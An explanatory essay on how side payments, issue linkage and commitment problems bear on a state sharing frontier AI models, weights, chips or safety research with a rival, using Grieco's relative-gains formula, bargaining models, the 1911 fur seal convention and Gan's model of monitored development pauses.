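# Side payments and issue linkage as compensation for sharing AI with a rival state

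## What a sharing state loses and how it could be compensated

A side payment is something of value that one party gives another to get it to accept an agreement it would otherwise refuse. States make such payments in money, goods or policy. They might also use them to settle the terms on which one state shares advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with a rival.

Suppose the United States considers giving China access to a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of the day. American officials might want Chinese developers to adopt the safety methods that come with it, or want China to hold back from some dangerous line of development in return. Both countries could gain, because Chinese firms would work with a better model than they can yet build and Americans would face a smaller risk of a serious accident abroad. But China starts from behind and has more to gain from the model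 itself, so the American lead would shrink. The United States would then suffer a relative loss, meaning that its position would worsen compared with China's even though both countries would be better off.

In this deal, the United States is the sharing state and China is the recipient. China could try to compensate the United States for its loss with cash or with concessions on another issue, such as tariffs. The second option would be issue linkage, which makes agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. If the two governments put the AI and tariff terms into a single agreement, it would be a package deal.

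### How much a state minds the gap

The claim that a state may turn down a profitable deal because its partner profits more comes from realism, the school of international relations that starts from the absence of any authority above states. The political scientist Joseph Grieco defended it in a much-cited article, *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Nobody enforces promises between states, and a state's security rests in the end on its capabilities relative to others', so a partner's larger gain today may become a danger later. Grieco put this into a formula for a state's utility, the overall value it places on an outcome:

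U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k were zero, the state would care only about its own payoff. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even among allies.

*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) applies Grieco's formula to a deal in which a state expects to gain 25 units and its partner 60. If k, the state's sensitivity to the gap, is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so it accepts. If k is 0.8, its utility is −3, and it refuses the deal despite the 25 units it would gain. Lieshout meant the example as a criticism, because Grieco had also written that a state will decline or sharply limit cooperation when its partner gains more, whereas under the formula a moderately sensitive state may still cooperate. The formula is the more useful of Grieco's two versions for studying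 compensation, because the gap counts as a loss that another benefit can outweigh.

Lieshout's second objection, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco left out the status quo. A state should compare a deal with what it expects to happen without one. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does. A rival that is already catching up in AI will close part of the gap even if nobody shares with it, so the sharing state should count as its loss only the rival's additional gains from sharing.

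The number of actors also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that concern for relative gains does impede cooperation when there are only two. Frontier AI is close to that case, because the United States and China are well ahead of other countries.

### Two meanings of "no worse off"

A negotiator who offers to leave the sharing state's net position unchanged could mean that the payment will leave that state no worse off than before the deal, or that it will restore the gap between the two states. A payment that restores the gap is gap-neutral.

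Compensating a state for its own loss can take a much smaller payment than preserving its position relative to its rival. *China and the USA*, a free online course from the Open University, gives the example of a trade deal that would bring the United States $50 million and cost China $10 million. The two would be $40 million better off in total, but China will refuse. The course then describes how a $20 million side payment from the United States would leave it with a gain of $30 million and China with a gain of $10 million. Half that payment would have covered China's loss, but the full $20 million still leaves the United States $20 million further ahead than before. Keeping the gap unchanged would take a payment of $30 million, which would leave each side with a gain of $20 million.

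The gap-neutral payment is the larger one whenever a deal creates a net gain for the two states together. If sharing AI makes the United States better off in absolute terms, it needs no compensation for its own welfare, but the gap-neutral payment could still be very large if the recipient gains much more. A cash payment has to cover half the difference between the two states' gains, because each dollar the recipient pays narrows the gap by two dollars. The sensitivity k affects how much the sharing state minds a shortfall, but not the size of the payment required.

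### Four forms of compensation

Grieco's formula can also be used to compare the things a recipient might offer. It can be written as U = (1 + k)V − kW, where V is the sharing state's payoff and W is the recipient's. The sharing state's utility U rises by 1 + k for each unit added to its own payoff and by k for each unit taken off the recipient's. A cash payment does both, so each unit transferred is worth 1 + 2k. With k at 0.7, the three values are 1.7, 0.7 and 2.4.

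Reciprocal concessions compensate the sharing state within AI itself. The recipient might open its own research to the sharing state, which adds to V and takes little from W, since the recipient keeps the knowledge it shares. Or it might give up a military use of AI, which lowers W. China would have trouble offering research as compensation. Many Chinese companies already release their models for anyone to download, along with detailed technical reports, as Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives. American developers therefore already get much of what China could offer without giving anything in return.

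Verification rights are agreed rights to inspect or monitor what the other party does. They add little to V directly and take little from W, but they provide valuable information. A sharing state that cannot see how the recipient uses a model has to allow for the worst, and inspection lets it narrow its estimate of W. Verification rights also make a promise of restraint worth paying for.

Limits on the recipient's compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, lower W and leave V unchanged. A state that did not care about the gap would concede nothing to get them. They are also wasteful, because a cap destroys value that a cash payment would have transferred from one side to the other. Their advantage is that they limit AI capability directly, provided that somebody can check and enforce them.

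Concessions on unrelated issues add to V, and they lower W by the value of what the recipient gives up, so linkage works best where the recipient can concede something that it values little and the sharing state values highly. The difficulty is that V and W measure everything a state cares about in a single unit, but the states in Grieco's theory worry about the gap because capabilities decide their security. For such a state, a tariff cut makes up for the lost lead only to the extent that the money it brings can buy the lead back. Linkage will look promising to someone who thinks wealth converts readily into AI capability, but not to someone who thinks a lost lead in AI is permanent, however generous the offer.

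### The fur seal convention of 1911

The United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain, acting for Canada, used a side payment to end a dispute over fur seals in the North Pacific. The seals bred on islands owned by the first three countries, but Canadian and Japanese crews hunted them at sea, where the islands' owners could not control the kill. In the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, signed in Washington on 7 July 1911, all four governments banned their citizens from hunting seals at sea north of the thirtieth parallel.

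Canada and Japan had the most to lose from the ban, and the treaty compensated them. The United States promised each of them 15 per cent of the skins it took every year on its own islands, and Russia promised the same. Japan owed each of the other three countries 10 per cent of the skins from its own herd on Robben Island. The United States also advanced Great Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect, which it could recover by keeping skins of equal value from their later shares.

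The treaty guaranteed Canada and Japan at least 1,000 American skins each in any year of normal killing. If the United States stopped the killing altogether, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, which it could again recover later with 4 per cent interest. If the American herd fell below 100,000 animals, the United States could stop and owe nothing. To enforce the ban on sealing at sea, any party's navy could seize an offending ship outside another party's territorial waters. All four parties also closed their ports to such sealing and their markets to skins without an official mark.

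The payments persuaded four states to sign the first treaty. The later *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* kept the ban, and a text of a later convention in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium still provides for dividing the skins.

The convention has limits as a precedent for sharing AI, though. It compensated Canada and Japan for lost income, which is the cheaper of the two kinds of compensation. The United States kept 70 per cent of its harvest, and no article was meant to preserve the four countries' relative positions. Officials could count the skins and look up their price in London. Because the payments were made every season, an owner could withhold them if hunting at sea resumed. A state that has handed over an AI model may have nothing comparable to withhold.

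### What the sharing state hands over

How much a sharing state loses depends on what it provides. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without permission. A state that sends weights to a rival cannot take them back.

Revocable access is use of a model or chips that the provider can later cut off. The recipient sends requests to a model on the provider's servers, or rents time on chips that stay in the provider's data centres. According to Chan, most leading American models already reach customers this way, through subscriptions or programming interfaces. Cutting off access does not undo what the recipient has already learned. One way to learn from a model is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American company Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to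 several Chinese laboratories. Chan takes these campaigns seriously but thinks distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

If the sharing state sells chips outright, the recipient can use them to train and run any models it chooses. China is short of computing power. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan reports, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A large sale of chips would reduce China's shortage, but a transfer of model weights would not.

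The fourth thing a state can share is safety research, meaning methods for testing AI systems and keeping them under control, without sharing the systems themselves. This usually weakens the state's position relative to its rival the least, though some safety research also makes models more capable.

The present gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of what the US would lose by sharing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead. Chan's figure, from April 2026, is vaguer: "several months or more". If seven months is right, the weights of the best American model would immediately give China what it would otherwise take seven months to reach. By Lieshout's reasoning about the status quo, the US would lose only those seven months, since China would have reached that level anyway. This probably understates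 the loss, because the gap doesn't measure how much each country would get out of the same model. China could use the better model to speed up its own research, and it is strong in the areas where a model becomes useful, such as manufacturing and robotics.

### Why rivals expect the other side to gain more

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the fear of unequal gains in AI safety research, where sharing seems most harmless. It argues that a leading state may hold back because cooperation could "differentially" advance its rival. The rival might apply the joint results to its own strategic systems or benefit from the knowledge and resources it receives for the project.

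They list three further risks. Safety work can also advance AI capabilities everywhere, which is unwelcome to a state that wanted those gains for itself. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, made models both safer and more capable. Joint work can also expose secrets outside AI. Two states can hardly study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure without discussing how that infrastructure works. Finally, a partner acting in bad faith could plant a backdoor in a shared system.

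Bucknall and colleagues considered four fields of safety research and judged two of them easier for rivals to cooperate on. One is verification, which develops methods for checking claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a training run used. These checks mostly confirm what a party has already declared, and the parties can agree in advance how much an inspector may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, fixed the resolution of the cameras used on surveillance flights. The other field is writing shared protocols, which record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues were warier of shared infrastructure, which a rival can use for other purposes, and of model evaluations, since tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons touch on state secrets. They based this ranking on argument, and nobody has measured how much a rival gains from each kind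 of work. Even verification carries some risk, because an inspector in a data centre may learn about its hardware and its weak points.

A clear example of a leading state sharing technology without payment comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The United States was also safer if Soviet warheads had them, so it had no relative loss to recover. By contrast, a frontier model's safety methods and capabilities are in the same set of weights, so a state cannot hand over one without the other.

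## What bargaining models say about the price

When sharing AI does reduce a state's lead, the recipient has to offer enough to make up for the loss without giving away everything it gains. The bargaining range is the set of payments that leave both states at least as well off as they would be with no deal. Grieco's formula, which subtracts k times the gap in the rival's favour from a state's own payoff, is enough to calculate both ends of the range.

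### The range when money closes the gap

Let G be the recipient's gain from the shared AI, c the cost to the sharing state, and T the payment from the recipient. With no deal, both states are at zero. With a deal, the sharing state has T − c and the recipient has G − T. Putting these into Grieco's formula gives the sharing state's utility:

U = (1 + 2k)T − (1 + k)c − kG

The sharing state accepts if U is at least zero, which means that

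T ≥ ((1 + k)c + kG) / (1 + 2k)

The recipient makes the same calculation from the other side. If it is equally sensitive to the gap, it accepts if

T ≤ ((1 + k)G + kc) / (1 + 2k)

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the range, (G − c)/(1 + 2k).

Suppose G is 10 and c is 2. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the later examples, because nobody has measured what a frontier model is worth to a rival state. If neither state cares about the gap (k = 0), both will accept any payment from 2 to 10. At k = 1 the range is 4.67 to 7.33, and at k = 4 it is 5.56 to 6.44. As k rises, the range narrows toward 6, the gap-neutral payment, (G + c)/2. At that price each state ends up 4 units better off and the gap doesn't change, so neither has a reason to refuse, however large its k.

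Concern for the gap therefore narrows the range of payments both states would accept, but some payment will still satisfy both whenever G is larger than c, whatever the value of k. A high k does, however, leave less room for disagreement about the facts. Suppose the recipient expects to gain 10 and the sharing state believes it will gain 13. At k = 1 they can still agree, because the sharing state wants at least 5.67 and the recipient will pay up to 7.33. At k = 4 the deal fails, because the sharing state wants at least 6.89 and the recipient will pay at most 6.44.

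The formula also covers a state that benefits from sharing, for which c is negative. If it gains 2 while the recipient gains 10, it will share without payment if k is at most 0.25. At k = 1 it wants a payment of 2, and at k = 4 it wants 3.33.

### When money cannot buy back the lead

This range depends on each unit of money narrowing the gap by two. At the other extreme, money makes the sharing state richer but leaves relative power untouched. The gap then stays at G + c whatever the recipient pays, and the sharing state needs

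T ≥ c + k(G + c)

That comes to 14 at k = 1 and 50 at k = 4, for a model that brings the recipient a direct gain of 10. The recipient might still pay that much if it values its improved position as much as the sharing state dislikes the loss. The most it would pay is then G + k(G + c), or 22 at k = 1 and 58 at k = 4.

| Sensitivity to the gap (k) | Range if payment closes the gap | Range if payment leaves relative power untouched |
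|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| 1 | 4.67 to 7.33 | 14 to 22 |
| 4 | 5.56 to 6.44 | 50 to 58 |

The ranges in the last column are sensitive to the recipient's motives and budget. A recipient that wants the model only for its commercial value will pay at most 10, so a sharing state with a k of 1 or more will reject its offer. A recipient willing to pay 58 but able to raise only 40 can't make a deal either.

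Most payments would probably fall between the two extremes, since a government can spend money on chips, power stations and researchers. If half of each payment counted towards closing the gap, the sharing state's lowest acceptable price would be 7 at k = 1 and 10 at k = 4. At k = 4, the lowest acceptable price is therefore 5.56, 10 or 50, depending on whether all, half or none of the payment converts into power.

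Busch and Muthoo (2025), in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, study how a limited budget can block a change that would increase two parties' combined gains. In their model, the parties bargain over one issue and then another, and a deal on the first alters their bargaining power on the second. The party that expects to be weaker later wants compensation now, but the other can't raise the money and can't commit to refrain from using its stronger position later. In one of their examples, two competing firms could save money by doing research jointly, but the firm with the better technology may refuse because it would have to share its advantage before they compete in the product market. They also find that the change is more likely to fail when bargaining power is very unequal, and more likely to succeed when the total gains from it are large.

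### How payments change the amount shared

The deal considered so far is all or nothing, but a state could also share a little, for example by giving a rival limited use of a model. The two states can then bargain over how much to share. *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, a working paper by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, models this kind of choice. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain freely and pay each other will settle on the arrangement with the greatest total value.

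Their model concerns two states in general, but it fits AI sharing closely. The sharing state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of an amount of access x at a price T. The recipient's payoff is v(x) − T, and each further unit of access is worth less to it than the one before. The sharing state's payoff is T − c(x), and each further unit costs it more than the one before. If the recipient refuses, each state gets its outside option, which is its payoff without a deal.

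If the states can't make payments, the sharing state offers just enough access to match the recipient's outside option. The amount shared then depends on how well the recipient can do by walking away, not on how useful the sharing would be. If the recipient's only alternative is to go without, the sharing state offers nothing.

With payments, the sharing state instead offers the amount of access at which one more unit is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the sharing state, v′(x) = c′(x). This amount maximizes their combined surplus. The recipient's outside option affects only the price, which is v(x) minus the value of that option. Kennard and colleagues also show that the amount stays the same if the recipient gets some of the power to make offers, so bargaining strength affects only how the two states divide the surplus.

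A cotton dispute between the United States and Brazil illustrates how side payments work. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies broke the country's trade obligations and harmed Brazilian exporters. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. Trade experts criticised the arrangement, but it let the United States pay to keep a policy that mattered more to it than to Brazil.

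The efficiency result depends on states being able to pay whatever the deal requires, or at least having budgets that are large relative to the stakes. The model has no separate term for relative gains, but the cost c(x) can include the sharing state's fear that its rival will gain more than it does. If that fear were strong, the state would share very little, and the outcome would still count as efficient.

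### Why payments can make agreement less likely

The sharing state may not know how good the recipient's alternative to a deal is. China, for instance, probably has a better idea than the United States of how soon its own laboratories could match an American model. Kennard and colleagues assume that the sharing state knows only how likely each possible alternative is. A more generous offer is more likely to be accepted, but it gives away more than necessary if the recipient would have settled for less.

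Kennard and colleagues prove that side payments sometimes make agreement less likely, although many scholars assume they make it more likely. Suppose x units of access are worth 10√x to the recipient and cost the sharing state x². The recipient's outside option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and the sharing state loses 1 if the talks fail. Without payments, the sharing state offers 0.45 units of access, and the recipient accepts with a probability of 67 per cent. With payments, it offers 1.84 units at a price of 7.98, and the probability falls to 56 per cent.

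The sharing state drives a harder bargain once money is available because it has to give up more to improve its offer. When it shares only a small amount of access, sharing slightly more helps the recipient much more than it hurts the sharing state. At 0.45 units of access, the sharing state gives up only about 0.12 for each further unit of benefit to the recipient. Once money is available, it improves its offer by cutting the price, and it gives up one unit for every unit the recipient gains. Agreement is now worth about seven times as much to the sharing state, but it must give up about eight times as much to win over one more kind of recipient.

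Payments can be worthwhile even if they make agreement less likely. In the example, they raise the sharing state's expected payoff from −0.47 to 2.12. The two states' combined expected gain over no deal also rises, from about 2.8 to 4.7, because the agreements they do reach are worth much more. The recipient is worse off on average because it no longer gets access for free.

The perverse result also depends on the sharing state being hurt when talks fail. If it loses nothing, it has no reason to give access away, so the chance of a real deal is zero without payments and 51 per cent with them. Selling a frontier model to a rival looks more like this case, since a leader that refuses keeps its lead. The other case would apply if the leader badly needed the rival to adopt its safety methods.

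### Hidden gains and indivisible models

The recipient may also know better than the sharing state how much it would gain from the AI (G). A gap-neutral payment rises by half a unit for every unit added to G, so a recipient that expects to gain a lot has a reason to pretend that it expects little.

Kennard and colleagues show that a sharing state can offer two contracts when it doesn't know whether the recipient places a high or low value on access. One gives a lot of access at a high price, the other gives less access at a lower price, and the recipient chooses. To keep a high-value recipient from choosing the smaller contract, the sharing state has to discount the larger one. It also cuts the access in the smaller contract below the efficient amount, so that a high-value recipient finds it less attractive. Sometimes the smaller contract becomes so poor that the sharing state does better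 by dropping it. A low-value recipient then rejects the remaining contract, even though a deal could have benefited both sides.

The problem gets worse when both sides have secrets. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, cites a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. If a buyer and a seller each have private information and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit them, no workable procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place, even when they can pay in cash. In AI sharing, the American government would know more about what its model can do and how much it fears losing its lead, while the Chinese government would know more about its own progress and plans.

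Payments may also fail if the states can share only everything or nothing. In an appendix to *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard and colleagues show that a payment can rescue an all-or-nothing deal only if sharing everything leaves the two states better off in total than no deal. Using the values from the earlier example, suppose that no deal leaves both states at zero. If a complete set of model weights amounts to 4 units of access, the recipient gains 20 and the sharing state loses 16, so a price between the two will work. If it amounts to 5 units, the recipient gains 22.4 and the sharing state loses 25, so no price is acceptable to both. Sharing 1.84 units would still gain them about 10 in total, but a model doesn't work with only a third of its weights. Revocable access avoids this problem because the provider can limit how much the recipient gets.

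### What linkage adds when no money can change hands

A government may be unable to accept cash for a strategic technology, even at a good price, because its legislature or voters would object. Issue linkage lets the other state offer concessions on another issue instead. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most of the well-publicised linkages of their day were attempts by countries to use their strength on one issue to win concessions on another. They argued that states could also link issues for mutual benefit, much as traders exchange goods.

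Willett (1980) argues in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations* that where direct side payments are not feasible, linking issues whose gains fall on opposite sides can increase the number of agreements that benefit everyone. Suppose the sharing state still loses 2 units by sharing AI and the recipient gains 10. If the recipient lifted a set of trade restrictions, it would lose 3 units and the sharing state would gain 7. Neither government would make its concession alone, but together the two concessions leave the sharing state 5 units better off and the recipient 7.

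With this package, the recipient gives up only 3 to provide 7, whereas with cash it would have to give up all 7. Linkage can therefore provide more compensation from a limited budget. But the recipient still gains 2 more than the sharing state, so a sharing state with a k above 2.5 would refuse the package. If the trade concession were one-fifth larger, each side would gain 6.4. This assumes, as before, that gains from trade can make up for a lost lead in AI.

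Adding issues can also make a deal impossible. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) used a range of international cases to study the effects of adding or removing issues and parties. He found that adding an issue can create or enlarge the bargaining range, which he calls the zone of possible agreement, but can also shrink or eliminate it. An added issue may also simply let a powerful party extract more from a weaker one.

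In the earlier cash deal, the recipient pays 6 and each side gains 4, so the deal creates 8 units of value. If the sharing state also insists on a territorial concession that is worth 3 to it but costs the recipient 12, the concession destroys 9 units and the package leaves the two states 1 unit worse off in total. No payment can then make the package acceptable to both, whatever the value of k. Dropping the territorial demand would solve this, but a government that has publicly linked the two issues may find that hard.

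Linkage also makes negotiations more complicated. Sebenius warned that unintended complexity, bureaucratic problems and the need for more information can upset simple calculations about linkage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit Sebenius, along with Tollison and Willett, with stressing that linkage raises the cost of negotiating. A trade ministry and an AI safety institute would have to agree on how to weigh their concerns against each other, then do the same with their foreign counterparts.

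Adding parties can sometimes make a deal possible when adding issues does not. Sebenius gave the example of a cautious buyer who won't pay the seller's price for a risky business alone but can afford it after bringing in partners to split the risk. Partners could also split the commercial risks of an AI deal. They would help less with the security risk, because a dangerous rival threatens each ally of the sharing state, and the allies cannot divide that danger among themselves.

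### When relative gains stand in the way

If a gap-neutral payment exists whenever a deal creates value, it isn't obvious why relative gains should ever block cooperation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that they do so only if the states can neither promise not to exploit their gains later nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. He credited Snidal with pointing out that realists had never explained why states couldn't divide the gains this way. Grieco replied that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely settle worries about unequal gains by bargaining.

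In the models, bargaining can fail for several reasons, though Grieco gives none in his reply. The recipient may have too little money, or money may not restore the balance. The states may disagree about what the AI is worth, or it may be impossible to share only part of it. Fearon added that risk-averse states that can't predict how the gains will be distributed may prefer the status quo to every possible division.

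Two states may also fail to agree because each is holding out for better terms. In Fearon's account, American leaders in the 1950s knew that the arms race was costly, but they expected the Soviet Union to tire first. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He called the bargaining power this gave the United States "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". An American government that expects its AI lead to grow could hold out for the same reason, even if the recipient's offer already lies within the bargaining range. A government that expects China to catch up would have more reason to make a deal early.

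Snidal also argued that concern for relative gains creates the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma between two states, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but that the concern matters much less if their absolute gains did not already have that structure. Suppose two states each gain 3 by cooperating, but if one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating is already tempting, and at k = 1 the cheater's utility rises to 10 under Grieco's formula. Suppose instead that the cheater would get only 1 and the other 0, as might happen if one state abandoned a common safety standard that works only when both use it. Cheating then has a utility of 1 + k, so cooperation remains better as long as k is below 2.

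The effect also weakens as the number of competitors grows. A state that refuses a profitable deal with one rival may fall behind others that accept similar deals. In frontier AI, this would matter more if other countries caught up with the United States and China.

In the political scientist Robert Powell's 1991 model, states care only about their own absolute payoffs, but one of them may be able to use a relative gain to attack the other. If war would do little enough damage to be worth fighting, each state has to worry about the gap in gains, and cooperation can collapse. If war would be too destructive, the same states can cooperate even when their gains are unequal. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, explains that Powell developed the idea in 1994, when he argued that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state cares about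 relative gains depends on its security environment, including whether attack is easier than defence.

Grieco challenged both models in an exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He considered Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons why states worry about gaps in gains. Snidal answered with another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disputed. Powell defended trying different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

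Grieco's objection to Powell has some force for AI, because a state might fear economic dependence or political interference as well as attack. But even if war is only one of several fears, Powell's argument suggests a way to lower the price. If k depends on what a rival could do with its gains, an agreement can reduce k instead of compensating the sharing state for it. The agreement might do this by keeping the shared AI out of weapons and letting inspectors confirm it. In the example where money leaves relative power untouched, reducing k from 4 to 1 would cut the sharing state's minimum price from 50 to 14. That would save the recipient 36 units, more than three times its direct gain from the AI.

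## What the models say about promises that must last

Suppose the United States sends China the weights of a frontier model in January. In return, China agrees to pay in ten yearly instalments, admit inspectors and keep the model out of its armed forces. By February China has the weights, and nobody can take them back. The United States has received only one payment, and China could stop keeping its promises in any later year.

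The bargaining range in the previous section is based on the assumption that both states deliver what they agreed to. A commitment problem arises when both sides want a promise made but one of them will later have a reason to break it.

### Why a promise can fail although both sides want it

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon showed how a commitment problem can lead to war between two states that hide nothing from each other. Both know that one of them is growing stronger. They could divide whatever they are arguing about peacefully, but the rising state will be able to demand more later, and no higher authority can hold it to the earlier terms. The most it can offer now is everything in dispute. If the other state's decline will be large compared with the cost of fighting, even that is too little, and the declining state does better by attacking now than by accepting the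 terms it would face later. This is true even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

A state asked to share its AI has an easier alternative, which is to refuse, but the reasoning is otherwise the same. Once the recipient has the model, it will keep paying only if stopping would leave it worse off. The sharing state can foresee this, so it ignores any promised payment that the recipient will have no reason to make. If the remaining payments don't make up for its loss, it refuses a deal that would have benefited both states if they had kept to it.

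Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated the most that a rising state can credibly promise. Two states divide a benefit of 1 unit a year, and a benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now. Let B be the value of the whole stream of benefits, and M the amount that the rising state could secure for itself from next year on without the other's consent. It will never settle for less than M, so it can promise at most

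1 + δ(B − M)

The 1 stands for this year's entire benefit, and the rest is the part of later benefits that the rising state would have no reason to take back.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so B is 10, and the sharing state can secure 5.6 by keeping its AI model to itself. If the recipient could secure 4 once it had the model, it can promise up to 6.4, and a deal is possible. If it could secure 5.6, it can promise only 4.96, and the sharing state refuses. Powell found more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the states' gain from agreeing.

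States often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon illustrates the limits of this with two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. A state that shares an AI model could respond to a missed payment, but a secret programme to build an AI system that brings military dominance might leave the betrayed state unable to retaliate.

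### How large a shift payments can absorb

Kennard and colleagues added changing power to their model of bargaining with side payments. The two states bargain twice, and one of them has a better outside option the second time. This rising state can pay the other, but only up to a fixed budget. The result depends on how much the rising state's outside option improves, with three thresholds, α < β < γ.

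| Improvement in the rising state's outside option | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to α | The states bargain as if power were not shifting |
| Between α and β | The rising state makes up for the shift with payments, and the agreement stays efficient |
| Between β and γ | The states keep the peace, but their agreement is inefficient |
| Above γ | No peaceful deal exists |

Between β and γ, the rising state would have to pay more than its budget allows. Suppose a recipient of AI owes 5 units for its improved position but can raise only 3. The sharing state would then make up the difference by giving less access than would be best for the two states together.

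In this model, power shifts whether or not the states reach an agreement, as it would if China caught up through its own research. But when a state shares AI, the deal itself causes the shift, and refusing prevents it. Above γ, the state will therefore probably refuse to share rather than go to war.

Nobody has estimated these thresholds for AI. China would gain about seven months from having the best American model's weights. If that mainly meant better commercial products, China could probably pay enough to make up for it. But a model that greatly speeds up AI research could turn those seven months into a much larger gain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on building security guarantees into AI chips, warn that an early lead could compound until other states have no practical chance of catching up.

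Researchers disagree about how much power such a lead would bring. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligent AI, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would give any state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. The state would have to reduce the harm from its rivals' retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept, which would take several demanding technical feats. But they add that rivals may act on the fear of such an advantage even if it is impossible. Payments therefore look workable for a model that is a few months ahead, but much less so for a system that either government expects to decide the balance of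 power.

### How long a promise of restraint can hold

A recipient could also offer restraint in return, for example by pausing some of its own AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals can keep such a promise. In the model, both countries pause and neither sells AI to the other, but it still shows what happens to the promise when the weaker country catches up.

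Gan's follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

ln(1 + rg/a) / r

months, where g is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and r is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. This simple version holds a constant, while the full model lets the follower's research speed up. Diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

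During a pause, both countries stop advancing and continue their safety research. Each fears that the other will carry on in secret. The leader's response window is the time it has to react after its rival starts to cheat. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because both continue to add compute, so a secret programme that starts later will run faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

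Gan then asks when both governments would choose to comply. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A government that cheats without being caught gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month and costs each country 27m. If it uncovers one in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Two conditions have to hold:

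- **Deterrence.** Cheating must pay no better than complying. With a response window of w months, this requires m ≥ 0.383/w, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1).
- **Participation.** Monitoring must cost no more than the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing, so m ≤ 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the two governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Even at the lowest sufficient level of monitoring, a cheat still has a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it, and is deterred only because the average payoff from cheating is no better than 2.5.

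| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
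| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, which leaves them less tempted to cheat and willing to spend more on monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation still holds at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. By then the model no longer applies, because the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the pause.

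The last row of the table is the most relevant to sharing AI. A follower that is still six months behind but has the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two such countries could start a pause only if monitoring were much cheaper. At half the cost, they would need a window of 3.45 months. A large sale of chips to China would move the two countries towards this case.

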